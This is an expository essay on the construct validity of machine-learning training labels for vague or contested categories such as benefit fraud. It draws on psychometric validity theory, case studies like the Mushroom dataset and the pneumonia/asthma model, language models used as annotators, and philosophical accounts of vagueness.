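# Construct validity of training labels when the target category is contested or vague

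## How a category becomes a column of labels

In supervised learning, a form of machine learning, a program uses past cases with recorded answers to build a model that can give answers for new cases. Courts in the United States use such models to estimate which defendants will be arrested again, and benefit agencies use them to choose which claims to investigate. The recorded answer for each past case is its label. The facts about a case that the model may use, such as a claimant's age or number of recent address changes, are its features.

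In the simplest arrangement, the labels form a single column of a table, with 1 for cases in the category and 0 for the rest. Training adjusts the model to bring its output as close as possible to P(label = 1 | features), the probability that a case with those features has a 1 in the column. If 60 of 200 past claimants with the same features have a 1, a well-fitted model returns about 0.30 for a new claimant with those features.

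That probability refers to the label in the column, but the people who act on it usually care about whether the claimant committed fraud or whether the defendant will commit another crime. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption that normally connects the two, that labels accurately measure the concept a model is supposed to learn. This assumption is harmless for some categories. It is harder to defend when the category has no clear boundary, or when informed people disagree about what belongs in it, because somebody still has to enter a 1 or a 0.

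### From a purpose to an entry

Suppose a woman on an income-tested benefit starts a part-time job and tells the benefit office six weeks later, by which time it has overpaid her somewhat. Under the scheme's rules, claimants are supposed to report changes "promptly". Her file then goes into a dataset with a column headed "fraud".

The labels in a column depend on decisions people made long before a given person's file arrived, starting with the column's purpose. An agency that mainly wants to recover its money cares about overpayments, whatever their cause, while one that wants to prosecute cares about deceit. The purpose should determine the construct, which is the category or quality that the label's makers intend it to record but that nobody can observe directly. Fraud and a patient's need for care are both constructs.

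The vocabulary comes from the quantitative social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought it to the study of computational systems. They begin by showing that measuring even a person's height requires decisions, such as whether hair and shoes count and whether standing height is the relevant quantity for someone who uses a wheelchair. Socioeconomic status is harder because it can't be measured directly. An analyst must infer it from indicators such as income, wealth, education and occupation. The rule or procedure that turns a construct into a recorded value is its operationalization. Often the rule simply substitutes a recorded outcome for the construct, such as rearrest for reoffending, and the result is called a proxy label.

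Jacobs and Wallach write the simplest such rule for socioeconomic status as a pair of equations. Let *s* be the person's status, *i* their true income and *î* the income on record. Setting *s* = *i* assumes that status consists only of income, and setting *î* = *i* assumes that the record contains no error. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Their example of the second kind of failure comes from Universal Credit, the British benefit system. Human Rights Watch reported that the system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and 29 April could have both payments fall in one window. The system would then add the payments correctly but treat the £2,000 total as the monthly wage and cut the benefit.

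For the late-reporting claimant, several rules are available, and an official could defend any of them:

| Rule for entering a 1 under "fraud" | What the office must have on file | Her entry |
|---|---|---|
| Any overpayment after an unreported change | Payment ledger | 1 |
| Report more than 30 days after the change | Two dates | 1 |
| Report more than 60 days after the change | Two dates | 0 |
| Investigator concludes that she hid the job knowingly | Interview and case notes | Depends on the investigator; blank if nobody investigated |

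The choice between 30 and 60 days is a problem of vagueness. "Promptly" has borderline cases that no further facts would settle, not even the exact hour she telephoned. The choice between the overpayment rule and the investigator's rule is contested, because informed people defend different definitions of fraud. They disagree about whether it requires an intention to deceive, and even a perfect transcript of her thoughts would not settle whether carelessness is enough.

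If a rule only compares two dates, a database query can apply it to every claimant in an afternoon. If the rule calls for judgment, the agency asks annotators to read each file and assign a label, which introduces further variation. Chew and colleagues distinguish three sources of this variation. Some files are ambiguous and would be hard for any reader to label. Some annotators lean consistently one way because of expertise or temperament. The same annotator may also label the same file differently on another day because they are tired or distracted. If two caseworkers disagree about the claimant, any of these could be the reason, and the single digit in the column does not show which.

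The digit also omits the six weeks, the size of the overpayment, her explanation and the caseworker's hesitation, so a claimant who forged payslips for three years can have the same 1. The omitted details may be recorded elsewhere in the file, and some may reach the model as features.

The choice of labeling rule changes the probabilities a model returns. Suppose that among the 200 past claimants with identical features, 60 reported more than 30 days late, and 24 of those reported more than 60 days late. A model trained under the 30-day rule returns 0.30 for the next such claimant, while one trained under the 60-day rule returns 0.12. Both models fit their labels as well as any model could. An official who sees only "probability of fraud: 0.30" cannot tell which rule was used.

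### Why accuracy does not choose the definition

Training a model on each candidate definition and keeping the definition whose labels it predicts best does not test whether those labels are right, because the score treats them as the standard. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls the usual practice the "label-matching" conception of accuracy, under which a model is accurate to the extent that its predictions match the labels in a reliable and representative dataset.

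The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), a dataset often used in teaching, contains 8,124 entries, each with 22 features, such as odour and cap colour, and a label of "edible" or "poisonous". The entries describe hypothetical samples of 23 species, based on an Audubon Society field guide. The guide had sorted the species into three classes: definitely edible, definitely poisonous, and of unknown edibility and not recommended. Whoever prepared the data combined the unknown class with the poisonous one.

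Models predict the resulting labels extremely well. The documentation in Georgetown University's *Mushroom Database (modified for instructional purposes)* lists a few rules that reproduce them. One rule, which classifies a mushroom as poisonous unless it smells of almond or anise or has no smell, gets 98.52% of the entries right and misses 120 poisonous ones. Adding three more rules, based on spore colour, the stalk, habitat and cap colour, raises accuracy to 100% using only six of the 22 features.

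A perfect score here means perfect agreement with a column that labels species "poisonous" if they are known to be poisonous or if their edibility is unknown. If the unknown species had been labelled "edible" or put in a third class, a different set of rules would have fitted the column, perhaps just as well. The merger is sensible for a forager, who should avoid both kinds of mushroom. It is an error for someone estimating how many species are toxic, and testing against the same column would never expose it. Later users cannot undo the merger either. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, point out that the dataset does not preserve which entries were of unknown edibility, so nobody can tell how many published results would have been different with three classes.

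Their second example comes from Mars, and the primary reports differ from their summary on an important point. *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE* (Barrett, Balme, Woods and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that maps the Martian surface from orbital photographs, built to help assess the landing site of the European Space Agency's Rosalind Franklin rover. Experts labelled about 1,500 small image sections by hand, each 128 metres square, using 14 terrain classes. The network scored 74.15% against the experts' labels, and 92.33% when the team combined the 14 classes into five broader groups (bedrock, non-bedrock, large ripples, small ripples and boulder fields).

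Högberg and colleagues call these figures accuracies and attribute the higher one to a newly trained classifier. The team's reports describe a single final run of the network and a different measure, mean intersection over union. This is calculated by dividing, for each class, the number of pixels that both the experts and the network assigned to that class by the number that either assigned to it, and averaging the results over the classes. *Mawrth Vallis, Mars, classified using the NOAH-H deep-learning terrain classification system* (2023) gives the same two figures for the tenth of the image sections that the team held back from training.

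The score rose from 74 to 92 only because the team changed what counted as a match; the network had learned nothing new. Merging classes can never lower plain accuracy, the share of pixels that the network gets right, because a pixel that was right before the merger stays right after it. A map with the single class "ground" would be right everywhere. Anyone who chose categories to maximize accuracy would therefore keep moving towards coarser ones.

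The lower figure is still useful. Barrett and colleagues found that the network did well on distinct features such as boulder fields and worse on the surface classes, with most of the confusion inside the broader groups. They attribute this to many of the surface classes shading continuously into one another, so that no procedure could divide them with complete reliability. This is a good reason to ask whether 14 classes are too many. But the hazard to a rover also varies within each of the five groups, so a planner who adopts the merged map for its better score may lose a distinction that matters for the rover's safety. Högberg and colleagues conclude that neither set of classes is "right" until someone specifies the use.

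Tal's main example shows the same gap, even though every label was correct. In the mid-1990s the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on models to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The label was whether the patient died. Caruana's neural network reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.86. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule-based program trained on the same data produced a human-readable rule that having asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because physicians sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment kept more of them alive.

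The column correctly recorded which patients had died under the care they actually received, but the physicians wanted to know who would be likely to die if all patients received the same care. A hospital that followed the model would have given asthmatics low priority. The team found the problem by talking to physicians about a rule they could read, and could not have seen it from the AUC of 0.86.

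### How data scientists choose a target

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare view of what settles the definition when accuracy cannot. The researchers interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each between September and December 2023. Participants first described a real project and how their team had chosen its target variable, the column that the model would predict. Then, in a hypothetical task, they chose a target for finding patients of high future "medical acuity", or students who were "academically at-risk", from a fixed list of available outcomes. The interviewer then showed them how well models predicted each outcome and asked them to reconsider their choice.

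These data scientists mostly started from data that already existed and adjusted the target until it was good enough, whereas textbook measurement starts with the construct, then moves to the instrument and then the data. Their approach is therefore called "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making things out of whatever is available. They weighed validity, in the sense of whether the target captured the intended concept, alongside four other criteria: predictive performance, simplicity, the resources a definition would require, and how easily it would carry over to another institution.

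Participants were more willing to compromise on validity than on predictive performance. They often accepted a weaker link to the concept in exchange for a simpler or cheaper target, especially when they thought little was at stake. But several held to fixed cutoffs for performance, and one would use an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to continue a project. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because performance can be reduced to one number, while validity needs several kinds of evidence and an argument.

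One healthcare researcher first tried to predict cardiovascular complications of diabetes. These were hard to predict, so the researcher switched to a measure of kidney function, which was more strongly connected to the biomarkers available as features. That connection was controversial because the biomarkers were closely related to the definition of the outcome itself. The researcher said that a model for clinical use would have required more caution, but this project aimed to demonstrate a new method. Still, the meaning of "health complications" had changed because the new definition gave better prediction scores.

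Other participants revised their definition or dropped the project when the labels did not fit the intended concept or use. A data scientist working with veterinary records found that clinicians could recognise diabetes in a dog but could not state a rule for it. Together they went through the written notes, found animals that the current definition had misclassified, and revised it, some 20 to 30 times. They stopped when the definition covered the main dimensions of the disease, and accepted that about a tenth of cases would be mislabelled. In another project, a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease predicted test results with good accuracy. Then the analyst noticed that the patients with test results were the ones who had already looked ill to a doctor, while the clinic meant to use the model on everyone who came in. The team found no workaround and dropped the project.

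The interviews covered only fifteen people, recruited through the researchers' professional networks, so they cannot show how common any of this is, and none of the projects concerned fraud or crime. They do show that competent practitioners redefine the target in response to its score, and that they can do so for defensible reasons. Guerdan and colleagues are therefore wary of making teams fix the definition before training anything, which they argue would also block repairs of the kind the veterinary team made. They propose that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion at the start, including validity, and abandon the project if no available target meets it. A benefit agency that followed this advice would have to write down, before it saw any scores, how closely its "fraud" column must track deceit.

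## What construct validity asks of a label

An agency that has written down how closely its "fraud" column must track deceit still has to find out whether it does, and it has no column of correct answers to check against. Psychologists had the same problem in the 1950s with tests of anxiety and intelligence. They developed the concept of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and argument support interpreting a measurement as a measure of its intended construct. Theorists have disagreed ever since about what this involves, and their disagreements matter for a category like fraud, which may have no single underlying attribute.

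### Five accounts of validity

If everyone accepts some criterion, it is easy to check a test by measuring the criterion and calculating its correlation with the scores. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is written for investigators who have no criterion they fully trust. It gives the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone else can reply that it might measure academic ambition. The case for anxiety then depends on the whole pattern of the test's correlations. In the example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They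 hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims, which counts against ambition.

The expectations behind such a pattern come from what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, a set of laws or rough regularities that connect constructs to one another and to what people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so a sparse network leaves the construct vague. Cronbach and Meehl expected research to reduce this vagueness, as it had for temperature. People first judged heat by touch. The mercury thermometer roughly agreed with touch but gave far more regular readings, and by the time the kinetic theory of gases explained why, touch was no longer the standard.

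That optimism applies only partly to fraud. Research can show how often late reporters have hidden income, but it cannot discover whether "promptly" means 30 days or 60, because no undiscovered law of nature would settle the question. Contested categories are harder than vague ones. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Similarly, if a study showed that a "fraud" column mostly picks up careless claimants, officials who disagree about whether fraud requires intent would disagree about whether the column measures fraud.

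Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, wanted the evidence to come from independent methods. Their procedure measures several traits by several methods and tabulates every correlation. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring one trait. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different traits, even when the method is the same. Published data often failed these tests badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, while their ratings of honesty correlated only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty, so the method mattered much more than the trait. If payment ledgers, interviews and court findings disagreed this much about who had committed fraud, the correlations alone would not show whether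 one of them was a bad measure or "fraud" covered several different things.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats what had been considered separate types of validity as evidence about one question, what a score means. It describes two ways a measure can go wrong. The measure can leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or it can be affected by something outside the construct (construct-irrelevant variance), as when a test of subject knowledge is so wordy that poor readers fail it. A rule that labels late claims as fraud has both problems. It misses claimants who file forged payslips on time, and it flags those who file late because they could not follow the office's letter.

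But what counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it is part of "mathematical power" as American mathematics teachers had defined it. Similarly, carelessness contaminates a measure of deceit, but a measure of neglected duties should include it.

Messick also counted the social consequences of a measure as evidence about its validity, but harm counts against validity only when it comes from one of the two faults. Later summaries often omit this restriction. If claimants with poor English receive more 1s because the letters confuse them, the measure is at fault. If a correct measure of deceit leads to harsh penalties, the problem is social policy. Applying this test requires deciding what the construct includes. An official who thinks fraud requires intent will attribute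 the penalties on careless claimants to measurement error, while a colleague who doesn't will see them as harm caused by the policy.

Kane, a theorist of educational testing, treats validation as the evaluation of an argument. Whoever proposes a use for a score writes out the inferences that lead from the observation to the decision, and others judge whether the argument is complete and plausible. For the claimant who told the office about her job six weeks late, the inferences might run from a ledger entry to an overpayment, then to a late report, a knowing concealment, and finally prosecution. An agency that only wants its money back can stop at the overpayment. Kane does not consider an interpretation valid unless it is well defined, so a column headed "fraud" with no stated meaning does not meet his standard, whatever data are collected.

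A tidy argument can still be incomplete. Messick examined Kane's own example, a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus. The example's seven assumptions did not cover whether strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others in the total score.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) reduces validity to two conditions. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, correlation is not enough. The loudness of thunder closely tracks the intensity of lightning, because both depend on the same discharge and its distance, but a sound meter does not measure light. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study how the attribute produces the score.

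This account leaves the least room for a category with no single attribute behind it. An intention to deceive is plausibly a real attribute, a fact about what a claimant knew and wanted. But officials assembled "fraud" under the overpayment rule from a ledger entry and a regulation. They may apply the rule correctly or incorrectly, but no separate attribute of fraud causes a case to be labeled 1.

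Yet the two conditions are lenient in another respect. If deceivers tend to report later than honest claimants, deceit causes some of the variation in a 30-day column. The column then meets both conditions as a measure of deceit, even if forgetfulness causes far more of the variation. The causal definition works well for exposing empty categories, but we still need something like Messick's two faults to judge how contaminated a label is.

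### Near-perfect agreement on the wrong thing

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same case gives the same result. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on a continuum, where reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Two annotators reading the same files with the same written guide are using very similar methods.

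Suppose an agency means deceit by "fraud", but its guide tells annotators to enter a 1 for any report more than 30 days late. Two annotators label 1,000 files. Imagine also that a perfect investigation later establishes who intended to deceive:

| Annotators' entries | Deceit | No deceit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both enter 1 | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Both enter 0 | 40 | 650 | 690 |
| They disagree | 0 | 10 | 10 |
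| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The annotators agree on 99% of the files. If each enters a 1 equally often, Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance, is 0.98, which most research teams would consider very good. But only one in five of the claimants both annotators marked had deceived anyone, and the annotators missed 40 of the 100 who had. On the 990 files where they agree, their label correctly records whether the claimant deceived anyone 72% of the time, while entering 0 for all of those files would have been correct 90% of the time.

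Hiring more annotators would not help, because every annotator who follows the agency's guide makes the same mistake. Jacobs and Wallach write each measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors centre on zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. They contrast this with the heights people give on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. When every measurement contains the same bias *b*, *x*ₙ = *t* + *b* + *e*ₙ, where *t* is the true value and *e*ₙ is random error, and the average approaches *t* + *b*.

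Low reliability is still a warning. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York City teacher with over 26 years' experience whose effectiveness a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so the model was probably measuring something other than effectiveness.

### Seven questions about one entry

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. For each aspect, the benefit office can ask a question about the late-reporting claimant. Suppose the office uses the 30-day rule, which labels her 1, and officials take the 1 to mean that she was deceitful.

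Face validity is whether the measurement looks plausible, which here means whether someone who knows her case would believe that she is a deceiver. She told the office about the job herself, which someone hiding it would be unlikely to do. This judgment is subjective and proves little by itself, but Jacobs and Wallach consider face validity a prerequisite for the rest.

A rule has content validity if it captures everything the office means by fraud and nothing else. To check this, the office has to say which understanding of fraud it has in mind, then compare the facts the rule uses with the facts that matter under that understanding. The 30-day rule uses two dates and ignores what she knew. The office also has to check how the rule combines those facts. A cutoff treats a delay of 31 days like a delay of three years, which makes little sense if longer delays are stronger evidence of concealment.

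Convergent validity is the degree to which a label agrees with other measures of the same construct. One test is whether her label of 1 matches the conclusion of an investigator who has interviewed her and read her messages to her employer. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this comparison is only as good as the other measure. Their example is COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring defendants, whose scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also use arrests as a proxy for crimes.

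Two columns can correlate strongly even when neither is a good measure of deceit. Suppose the office compares its 30-day column with its overpayment column. In each, 10% of the variation comes from deceit, 70% from forgetfulness and slow paperwork that affect both columns alike, and 20% from errors specific to that column, with all these sources independent. The columns will correlate at 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80, which looks like strong support, but each correlates with deceit at only √0.10, or about 0.32. The correlation between the columns would still be 0.80 if deceit had no influence on either and the shared influences accounted for 80% of the variation in each.

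Discriminant validity depends on whether her 1 reflects some other construct, such as difficulty reading official letters or a job with irregular hours. Campbell and Fiske describe a classic failure of this kind, a test of "social intelligence" that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three parts of the test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a general mental-ability test at 0.29 to 0.48, so there was no evidence that the test measured a separate ability. If the "fraud" column tracks reading difficulty better than it tracks investigators' findings of deceit, the office's label has a similar problem.

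Jacobs and Wallach use "predictive validity" to mean that a measurement predicts relevant facts that the labeling rule did not use. If a 1 in the 30-day column indicates deceit, claimants with a 1 should be more likely than others to have made false statements on unrelated forms. A model's accuracy on new cases does not test this, because the model could predict the column perfectly even if the column did not predict false statements elsewhere.

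Hypothesis validity, which some traditions merge with predictive validity, concerns whether the measurements support substantial hypotheses about the construct. For example, the office could text a random half of claimants to remind them to report new jobs. The reminder should affect people who forget more than people who are hiding something. If "fraud" falls by half among those who receive it, many of the cases labeled fraud were probably forgotten reports, although the message may also deter some deceivers by making them think the office is watching.

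The last aspect, consequential validity, concerns what happens to her and to other claimants because of the label. If owning up after six weeks brings a fraud marker, the next claimant in her position has a reason to keep quiet, and the rule will have produced some of the concealment it was supposed to detect. Jacobs and Wallach go further than Messick and hold that nobody should use measurements in a setting where the consequences compromise values worth upholding, whatever the source of the harm. Messick's narrower test is more useful for diagnosis because it separates a bad label from a bad penalty, which the office would fix in different ways.

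### When the features contain the definition

Some labels can make a model look excellent for a trivial reason. Sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure in response to infection, illustrates this because no single test detects it. Under a 2016 international consensus definition, a patient has sepsis if clinicians suspect an infection and the patient's score on an organ failure scale rises by at least two points. The scale grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 using routine measurements. For example, a platelet count below 100,000 per microlitre scores at least two points.

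Suppose a hospital applies this formula to its records to produce sepsis labels, then trains a model whose features include the same platelet counts and other measurements. The model can score almost perfectly by relearning the formula, even if the formula is a poor guide to which patients need treatment. Testing the model on new patients will not reveal the problem, because the same formula produced their labels. The kidney-function target in Guerdan and colleagues' interviews came close to having this problem.

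Removing the defining measurements from the features helps only partly, because other features may reveal them. A drug given for low blood pressure, for example, strongly suggests that the patient's blood pressure was low. The hospital could also use only measurements from before a certain hour to predict the next day's label. This is a useful forecasting task, but the model is still predicting the formula's result, and a patient whose platelets are low today will often have low platelets tomorrow. To learn whether the formula identifies sepsis, the hospital needs labels from another source, such as specialists who review the whole chart and the patient's later course. Their judgment won't be fully independent of the formula, because they look at the platelet count too.

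The benefit office can make the same mistake more easily. If its features include the date a job started and the date the claimant reported it, a model predicting the 30-day column only has to learn to subtract one date from the other. Its near-perfect accuracy would not be evidence that the column measures deceit.

### Language models as annotators

Researchers now often use large language models to label documents, and they usually check the labels by comparing them with human ones. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons*, argues that this check establishes reliability but not validity, because a model can reach the human answer through a feature that merely accompanies the construct. For example, a model labeling benefit files for fraud might rely on the phrase "failed to disclose". Caseworkers may write that phrase once they already suspect fraud, so the model would often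 agree with them without weighing any evidence of intent.

Pita draws only on other people's experiments. In one, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and rated how attracted the daters were to each other. The model's ratings correlated with the humans' at between 0.21 and 0.35, but both sets of ratings correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the pair exchanged contact details. Both the model and the humans treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. The correlations are small and come from a single study of prediction, so they illustrate shared error but don't show how common it is.

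A larger study had four language models apply 19 codes to 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the codes, the models' errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics. For the low educational ambition code, the errors differed enough between refugees and hosts to reverse the relationship that a researcher would have reported. A conventional model trained on the sociologists' codes had skewed errors for only one code. This suggests that the task's difficulty did not cause the language models' skew, but the team did not establish what did.

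Small changes to the instructions can matter as much. In a study of moral language, researchers asked a model to find appeals to "authority", a category in a theory that sorts moral concerns into types. The model applied the label 96% more often than human coders did. With worked examples added to the instructions, it applied the label to the same texts 38% less often than the humans did. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these figures are no guide to current error rates. But even if a stronger model agreed with human coders more often, that would not settle which concept the labels measure.

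Pita's remedy, "grain calibration", splits a construct into yes-or-no questions. For "care", another category in the same theory, the questions are whether the text refers to suffering or vulnerability, whether a sentient being's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes an evaluative stance towards the suffering. The model must quote the words that support each answer, and a stated formula combines the answers into a label. The researcher fits the formula's weights to human labels, then checks the weights against the theory. If nearly all the weight falls on the first question, the procedure is detecting vocabulary, no matter how often its labels match human ones.

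This makes the labelling easier to inspect, though Pita leaves a full demonstration to a later paper. A supporting quotation shows that evidence for an answer exists, but not that the model used it. Since the weights come from human labels, a mistake the humans share can pass into the formula. Pita also accepts that a faithful procedure built on a mistaken theory will measure the wrong construct. For benefit files, one official would include the question "Did she know that she had to report the job?" and another would leave it out. The list of questions would at least show their disagreement, which a single instruction to "label fraud" would hide.

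### Does validation need a settled theory?

Construct validation seems to require agreement that a contested category lacks. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that public validation is impossible unless the users of a construct accept substantially the same network, and no such agreement exists about fraud. Without it, a failed prediction is hard to interpret because the measure, the theory or the design of the study may be at fault, so a determined official could always explain a bad result away. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026), a review of AI-generated measures in economics by Dell and Rambachan, similarly argues that if the theory is weak, a measure's failure to fit it may count against the theory and not the measure.

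Some traditions of measurement require a single understanding of a construct before anyone can establish that a measure covers its content. Others require only that whoever makes the measure state which understanding they are using. Jacobs and Wallach prefer this weaker requirement as more practical, because people often need to measure things whose meaning they dispute. Cronbach and Meehl's text also allows this approach. They ask the investigator to specify the network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it, and they leave anyone who rejects it to validate the test under their own definition.

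The reply succeeds, but the validity it offers is conditional on the chosen definition. An agency can state that by fraud it means knowingly concealing a change of circumstances, and then gather evidence on whether its labels track that, without first settling what the word should mean. An official who thinks carelessness also counts as fraud can accept the results as results about concealment and still reject the labels as a measure of fraud. The evidence cannot show that the agency chose the right definition. Dell and Rambachan make the same reservation about AI, which can draft many definitions and test what each implies with little effort, but cannot determine which one answers the research question.

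Stating a reading of the label also makes a bad result harder to explain away. Cronbach and Meehl hold that changing the network after a failed prediction redefines the construct, and that the new version must be tested on fresh data. If the agency finds that its column does not track concealment and decides that the column meant "failure to take reasonable care" all along, it cannot use the old study to support the new meaning. The agency could also rename the column "reported more than 30 days late". It would then need to show little more than that its dates are correct, but anyone who wanted to treat a late claimant as a fraudster would have to justify that inference separately.

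## Vague, contested and indeterminate categories

An agency that renames its column to "reported more than 30 days late" makes its entries clear. But most agencies will still want to know which claimants committed fraud, and their caseworkers will label the same file differently. Four conditions can produce such disagreement even among careful people, and each needs a different remedy.

Some categories, such as "promptly", are vague because they have borderline cases that no further facts would settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls these absolute borderline cases, to distinguish them from cases that are unsettled only because the means at hand are inadequate. A boy may look like a borderline case of obesity until his mother calculates his body mass index, but no calculation would settle whether six weeks is "prompt".

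Another is a contested category such as fraud, which officials can define differently even when they agree on every fact in the file.

An ambiguous instruction has two meanings, and its author intended one of them. Suppose that under the labeling guide, annotators enter a 1 if the claimant did not report the job "within a month". One annotator counts from the claimant's first day of work and another from the claimant's first payday. The guide's author can clear this up in one email. An email could not settle the meaning of a vague word this way because, according to the encyclopedia, a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it.

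The last condition is an outcome that nobody can observe, even though its definition may be perfectly clear. If the office stops a woman's benefit in March, she has no chance to report her new job in April, so nobody can find out whether she would have.

| Condition | Example | What would end the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vague category | Is six weeks "prompt"? | No fact about the case; someone has to stipulate a cutoff |
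| Contested category | Is carelessness fraud? | An agreed definition |
| Ambiguous instruction | A month from the first day or the first payday? | A clearer instruction from its author |
| Outcome nobody can observe | Would she have reported the job if her benefit had continued? | Only a record of events that never took place |

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity using invented words for numbers. A number is "nice₁" if it is greater than 15 and not nice₁ if it is less than 13. The rule leaves 13, 14 and 15 open, so the word is vague. "Nice₂" has two complete definitions, greater than 15 and greater than 14, so it is ambiguous. "Nice₃" means greater than 15. It is general, since it covers infinitely many numbers, but it is neither vague nor ambiguous.

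People often call a statement vague when it is only too general. In *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, Soames (2010) recalls telling a benefits officer that his two children were both over 21. The officer replied that this was too vague, because some children stayed eligible until their 26th birthday. The answer involved no borderline case, and the children's dates of birth would have made it specific enough. Many benefit files that seem difficult also lack only a date, and finding it would resolve them.

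The conditions can also occur together. In a nineteenth-century New York case, an inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil, and the defendant objected that whales are not fish. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) treats this as ambiguity between an everyday and a scientific sense of "fish". But the category was also contested, because the two men disagreed about which sense should decide whether the defendant owed the fee. Asking them what they meant would not have ended the dispute. The court chose the everyday sense, and the inspector won.

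### What is true of a borderline case?

Vagueness produces the sorites paradox. For example, a report made on the first day is prompt, and if a report made on one day is prompt, surely one made a day later is too. Repeating that step often enough leads to the conclusion that a report made after ten years is prompt. Anyone who rejects the step seems to accept that promptness ends on some particular day.

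Epistemicists accept that there is a last day on which a report counts as prompt. Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, holds that statements made with vague terms are true or false, but that in borderline cases we cannot know which, because knowledge requires a margin for error. If someone knows that a report after *n* days is prompt, a report after *n* + 1 days must also be prompt, or the person was right only by luck. So nobody can know which day is the last prompt one. That day depends on how a great many speakers use the word, and Williamson compares its unpredictability to that of long-range weather.

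A labeler who accepts epistemicism would keep one column with one true value for each file. If two annotators disagree, one of them is wrong. Many methods for correcting label noise also assume a hidden true label. But epistemicism gives no reason to expect that more annotators will reveal the answer in a borderline case, since they all need the same margin for error, so the labeler should record such a case as "unknown".

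Many philosophers doubt that vagueness is a matter of ignorance. In Dorr's *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, someone who knows every relevant fact about a glass that is two-thirds full still doesn't want to answer yes or no when asked whether it is "pretty full". *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov, 2015) compares the idea of a hidden boundary to the idea that a newborn has a correct name before anybody chooses one. Wright (1995) also criticizes the ignorance view in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, and a later summary of that paper describes a borderline case as one where two conflicting verdicts can each be unobjectionable. If that is right, two annotators can disagree about the six-week report without either having made a mistake.

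Fine's 1975 account, supervaluationism, treats vagueness as a gap in meaning. A sharpening is one way of filling that gap, and it is admissible if it respects the clear cases and the word's connections with other words. A vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise. Suppose the admissible cutoffs for "promptly" run from 14 to 60 days. A report on day 3 is prompt, a report after three years is not, and a report after six weeks has no settled status. A labeling scheme that follows this account labels a file 1 for lateness only if the report is late on every admissible cutoff, labels it 0 if the report is late on none, and leaves the rest blank. The blanks mark unsettled cases rather than missing data, so nobody should fill them in by guessing.

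But blanks lose some information. Fine gives the example of a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both unsettled, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the line makes it both. Fine calls such links penumbral connections. Similarly, two claimants who report after 40 and 50 days may both be borderline, but the first cannot be late if the second is prompt. If both labels are left blank, a later analyst could enter that combination unless the number of days is kept too.

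Another problem is that the account's own boundaries are vague. It is unclear whether a 61-day cutoff is admissible, so the agency now has two doubtful lines instead of one. Fine accepted that most vague words have borderline cases of being borderline. Supervaluationists must also say that there is a last prompt day, since this is true on every sharpening, even though it is not true of any particular day that it is the last. Fine has since proposed a different theory.

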